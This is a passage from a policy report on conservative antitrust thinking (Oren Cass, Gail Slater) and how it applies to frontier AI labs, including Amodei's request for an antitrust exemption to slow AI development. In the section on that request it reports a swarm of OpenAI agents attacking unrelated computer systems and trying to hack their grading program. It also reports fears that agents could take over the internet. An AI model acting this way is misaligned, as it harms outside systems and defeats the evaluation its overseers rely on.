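| Consumer welfare, as Bork defined it | A net loss to everyone combined, including the company's owners | No harm from the price rise, because the combined gain is $1.5 million |
| Consumer welfare, as Meador defines it | A loss to users or advertisers, whatever the company gains | Advertisers lose $19.5 million; any decline in search quality is a further harm |
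| Neo-Brandeisian | Harm to consumers, and also to workers, businesses and citizens | The same losses, plus the exclusion of rivals, websites' dependence on one company and its control over what people find |

Bork would not have wanted a court to do this sum, because he thought judges could not measure efficiency reliably. The sum only shows whose gains his definition includes. The neo-Brandeisian row follows *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?*, a Yale Law Journal essay which argues that the consumer welfare standard overlooks the power of large businesses over people as entrepreneurs, workers and citizens. A conservative worried about censorship might add political bias in the search results. Under either version of consumer welfare, that bias would matter only if it made the service worse for users and resulted from the loss of competition.

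The choice of standard has mattered less in the Google search case, which the government won on traditional grounds. Sagers described the reasoning in all the major Big Tech suits as thoroughly traditional.

### Slater's year at the Justice Department

Slater's career is the best test so far of this movement's influence. She worked on telecommunications and cybersecurity at the National Economic Council in Trump's first term and later advised Vance on economic policy in the Senate. The Senate confirmed her 78–19 on 11 March 2025 to lead the Antitrust Division. RealClearMarkets' *Elon Musk Needs to Have a Talk With Trump's Khanservatives* (2025), which applied the label to both Slater and Vance, reported that Rand Paul was the only Republican to vote against her. She distinguished her approach from Khan's. In UnHerd's *MAGA’s ideological antitrust battle* (2025), an interview that September,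 she said she aimed to be a "cop on the beat" who would pursue violations without holding up harmless deals.

By then Slater had already lost a major fight over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks. The Justice Department had sued to stop the deal because the two companies would control 70 percent of their market, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The department then settled. Two of Slater's senior colleagues, Roger Alford and Bill Rinner, opposed the settlement and lost their jobs. In a letter published by Sen. Booker's office, senators cited reports that political operatives and lobbyists, including the conservative activist Mike Davis, had negotiated the settlement outside the division's usual channels. Alford publicly accused lobbyists and officials of improper influence.

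Slater left on 12 February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) noted that she gave no reason in her announcement, but according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*, the White House had asked her to resign. Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026) attributed her removal to a series of disputes she had lost to senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement. The latest was over settlement talks with Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, weeks before its monopoly trial. Attorney General Pam Bondi had also overruled her on a personnel decision. Anonymous sources in the ABA Journal's *Justice Department's head of antitrust resigns amid tensions on enforcement* also described a conflict over how aggressively to enforce the law.

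Trump's allies explained Slater's removal differently. Davis had recommended her for the job and later recommended firing her. He denied that her removal helped corporate clients, the Washington Examiner reported, and other allies said the change would strengthen enforcement. Alpert's Barron's article, *Is DOJ Antitrust Chief's Departure the Triumph of Lobbyists?*, cites a Fox News report that the administration suspected her of leaking to Semafor. The suspected leak was about the conflict over Live Nation, so both explanations could be true.

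The department soon settled with Live Nation. In August, The A.V. Club's *Trump reportedly handed a golden ticket to Ticketmaster* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had received the good news after a meeting in the Oval Office. A group of states continued the case, and in April a jury found that Live Nation had broken antitrust law, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The verdict suggests that the department could have won if it had not settled.

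By April 2026 Slater had joined American Compass as its Competition and Technology Policy Chair, to advise on those subjects and argue publicly for a conservative competition policy. Cass said Slater had already had a "transformative impact" on enforcement. Her statements at the Justice Department were those of a government official, not the think tank's positions. In September, *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) reported that she had discussed returning to private practice to advise companies seeking the administration's approval for mergers.

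Conservative supporters of antitrust had enough influence to get Slater, one of their own, appointed, but not enough to protect her when she got in the way of deals that other Trump allies wanted. Matt Stoller, a prominent anti-monopoly writer, called her firing a "Huge L for the populists on the right" in a post quoted by Common Dreams, although he did not admire her record. The federal suits against the four Big Tech companies continued after she left.

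Sagers had predicted something like this while Slater was still in office. He thought officials of both parties had made dramatic promises about antitrust without changing enforcement much, and he expected moderate "consensus" enforcement to continue under Trump. He took Meador's paper more seriously because it addresses the fear of over-enforcement that shapes how judges apply the law. Judges might be more willing to give up that fear if both Republicans and Democrats told them it was mistaken. But he thought the change might remain academic for some time, "and maybe forever".

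## How these views apply to frontier AI companies

Cass divided the Big Tech debate into three problems in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now raise versions of all three. Brad Littlejohn and Slater provide the clearest evidence of how people connected with American Compass see these companies. Littlejohn has written about them under his own name, and Slater discussed them as a government official before she joined American Compass.

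### Littlejohn on the right's split over AI

Littlejohn's *The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion article in the Christian news magazine WORLD, describes a rift between the "tech right" and social conservatives. It contrasts two events on the same day in September 2025. At a White House dinner, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives praised President Trump. At a conservative conference nearby, Hawley warned that AI was entrenching "the people who are already the most powerful".

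Littlejohn was less hostile than some speakers, one of whom called AI developers traitors. He wrote that people can oppose a company's business model, or its founders' ideology, without opposing the technology. He called AI "a technology we still (for now) have power to steer" and thought people should choose its direction through politics. The article does not mention antitrust. His concern for children and families is closest to Cass's third problem, the harm that digital markets themselves cause.

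He came closer to stating an organisational view in an interview for Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2025). He said some White House staff shared American Compass's concern that tech and AI companies push addictive products on children and have too much market power, but the people advising Trump on AI disagreed. He said this might be because tech executives had "cozied up to the White House" and were controlling policy behind the scenes, or because officials sincerely believed that AI was so new that they should pause and rethink how to regulate technology.

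Axios suggested another reason, which was that conservative lawmakers had mostly used antitrust to complain about censorship, and that complaint became less urgent once the companies changed their behaviour under Trump. This is a good argument for separating the problems, as Cass does. A politician who supports antitrust only to stop censorship has little reason to keep supporting it when the censorship stops, even if the companies are as powerful as before.

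Republicans have also disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Meraz, Gaitan and colleagues (2025), a group of start-up founders, had told Congress that fifty different sets of state laws would break small companies. Trump returned to the idea of limiting state AI laws in December 2025 with an executive order on a national AI policy. It is not clear whether American Compass has taken a position on the ban, or how far Cass has applied his own argument to AI companies. The think tank supports age checks in app stores, but that does not answer either question, because Littlejohn wants Congress to require the checks and they regulate app stores, not AI models.

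### Slater's case for antitrust before regulation

In *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, a September 2025 speech, Slater argued that antitrust is better suited to a young industry than early regulation is. She said that rules written in advance may steer the whole industry away from untried ideas, and that large companies can more easily afford compliance.

However, lawsuits are slow. The Google search case was filed six years ago, about two years before ChatGPT's release, and is still on appeal. Reason objected that antitrust can be captured too, since agency leaders who take orders from the president can start lawsuits at will. Slater's removal and the Live Nation settlement that followed lend that objection some support.

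Slater did not think enforcers should simply wait. The AI industry has several layers, starting with the chips and data centres that supply computing power. Developers use that power and large amounts of data to train models, and other companies build applications on the models and distribute them to users. A company that controls one layer may be able to shut out rivals in another, and Slater called shutting out rivals in this way a legitimate subject for antitrust inquiry at every layer.

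She said most about data. A search engine with more users collects more queries, which improve its results and attract still more users. She expected this effect to be much larger in AI. Public text is limited, so private data will become more valuable, and a company might buy a healthcare business partly for its records, or to keep them from a rival. She also warned that a monopolist may use privacy as a pretext for refusing to share data. Open models, which start-ups can adapt without depending on one supplier, would make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

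The Google search ruling was her main example. The competitors entitled to Google's data include AI companies, because Judge Mehta did not want Google to use its dominance in search to dominate generative AI too.

Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, was less worried about concentration. In March 2026 he said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that each week one lab's model overtook another's on some test. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that he thought concentration did not seem to be a problem "right now" and that enforcers should hesitate to intervene.

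Baasch and Slater could both be right, because he was counting the companies that make models and she was asking who controls what those companies need. Five labs may compete fiercely even if they all depend on the same chipmaker, or if one of them owns the phone software customers use to reach the others. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson combined the two views in August 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks in chips, electricity and construction. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) notes that the FTC had already said it was "very carefully monitoring" the inputs to AI.

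A market of five labs would also count as highly concentrated under the merger guidelines that Slater and Ferguson kept from the Biden administration. The guidelines measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results, and any total above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five labs with equal shares would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and unequal shares would score higher. That does not mean the labs have done anything unlawful. But in such a market the guidelines presume harm from a merger that adds more than 100 points, and a merger between two of these equal labs would add 800.

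### The request for an antitrust exemption

Slater and Baasch both assumed that rivalry between labs is good. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the rivalry had become dangerous and asked for an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds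 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

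Others had raised the idea before Amodei. Earlier in 2026, senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The Trump administration called that "moat-digging", according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

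Ferguson had responded within days of Amodei's essay. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy described his remarks in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) as the first public sign of the administration's view. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

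Ferguson's objection depends on newcomers facing the same limits as the leading labs or having to pass tests they could not afford. If the leading labs agreed to slow down and nothing else changed, smaller labs could catch up, and the agreement would hardly protect the leaders. Amodei had tried to meet this concern in an August post, archived by The Code, where he said Anthropic designs its proposals to burden frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a California safety law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. That exemption helps a start-up while it is small, but it does less for one that has nearly reached the frontier and must then stop at a limit its established rivals helped to write.

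Critics on the left doubted that the labs could supervise themselves. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was then winning. Amodei had compared his proposed outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors have government authority, whereas evaluators who depend on a lab's cooperation, and may hope to work there, are more like Enron's auditors. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

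### What existing law allows

Some cooperation on safety is probably lawful already, but a joint slowdown is harder for antitrust lawyers to defend than some other kinds of cooperation. No court has ruled on such an agreement between AI labs, so the table gives a rough reading of the general rules.

| Agreement between labs | Probable treatment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety test results or reports of incidents | Rule of reason; usually defensible | Labs also exchange prices or release plans |
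| Setting a common testing standard | Rule of reason; usually defensible | The standard keeps out newcomers |
| Delaying training or release together | High risk, possibly illegal whatever the benefits | Customers lose better products that competition would have produced |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust may deter labs even from joint testing and sharing information. An article in Lawfare proposed that the two agencies issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. According to a comment from the Mercatus Center, the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked in February 2026 whether to issue new ones. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends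 to challenge a plan. ProMarket recommended this route for labs that work together on cyberdefence, partly to keep their coalition from becoming a cartel.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They might say that a safer model is a better product, but a runaway AI system could hurt many people who are not customers.

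Guidance also does not prevent private lawsuits. In September 2026 an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Labs would be open to such suits even with a favourable letter from the Justice Department. The experts argue persuasively that joint testing needs no exemption, but they do not offer a safe legal route to the agreement Amodei most wants.

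In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would govern the pace of frontier development more generally. Companies that each obey a legal limit are not making an agreement with one another, so they would have much less need for an antitrust exemption. But Slater warned against this kind of early regulation.

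### Where American Compass's arguments lead

There is no known statement on the exemption from American Compass, or from Slater since she joined. Their earlier arguments allow some inferences about what they might think, but neither has taken those positions.

Slater's arguments weigh against an antitrust exemption. MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms* reported that, while in office, she rejected the idea that AI companies should escape antitrust law because they matter to national security. PYMNTS quoted her calling that claim "almost like an argument for a de facto exemption". An exemption for safety would have a different justification, but it would also mean enforcers standing back because the technology is so important. Slater had also warned that powerful companies lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and she said that America would win the AI race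 through rivals pushing each other to do better.

Cass's arguments give more support to a slowdown, because he thinks competition can make some harms worse. A lab that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers to one that does not. This supports a limit on every lab, but it does not support letting the labs write that limit themselves. Because Cass also sees markets as products of rules that lawmakers can change, his reasoning fits a law better than a private agreement.

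If so, Cass and Slater have more to disagree about in safety legislation than in the exemption. Slater's preference for lawsuits is least convincing on safety, because an antitrust suit follows unlawful conduct, and a lab that competes fairly can still release a dangerous model. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when a court can later restore competition, but a court could not undo the kind of attack Amodei fears.

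### Cass's three problems at OpenAI

Applying Cass's division to a single lab, OpenAI, shows which of his remedies for Big Tech also apply there. This application is this report's, not American Compass's.

**Market power.** A start-up that sells software for checking contracts might pay OpenAI for the model behind it. If OpenAI then launched its own contract checker, it could charge the start-up more or give it slower service. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose barring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from unjustly discriminating in this way. Cass proposed similar utility-style regulation for Facebook, but his natural-monopoly argument is weaker here because a start-up can use OpenAI's model whether or not anyone else does. The start-up can also switch to another lab as long as several sell comparable models. The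 case for regulation would be stronger if switching became expensive, or if user data gave OpenAI a lasting lead like Google's in search. A breakup would be premature, since nobody has shown that OpenAI has a monopoly. In search, OpenAI is a challenger and could benefit from the data that Google must share.

**Political influence.** In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that AI companies have "the possibility of influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users". Facebook exercises such influence mainly by choosing which posts people see, but ChatGPT writes the answer itself. Section 230 may not protect OpenAI, because the words are not a user's. A duty to carry all lawful speech would make little sense for a product that gives one answer at a time. Slater's solution to political bias was competition between models with different viewpoints. That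 helps people who compare several chatbots, but not those who ask only ChatGPT about an election.

Axios reported that by November 2025 OpenAI faced seven lawsuits in California alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries. If a chatbot keeps people talking in ways that harm them, breaking up its maker would not help, and competition for users among the resulting companies might make the harm worse. American Compass's principle of protecting children from interactive platforms seems to apply directly. Its principle of human judgment would apply more to an employer that used ChatGPT to reject job applicants than to OpenAI.

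Amodei's fear of losing control of AI is harder to classify. It is most like Cass's third problem, because a swarm of agents that attacks outside computers harms people who never chose to use it, and a small lab's agents could do the same. But Cass was describing companies that profit from the harmful conduct itself. Labs don't profit from losing control of their agents, though they do profit from moving quickly, which makes such an accident more likely.
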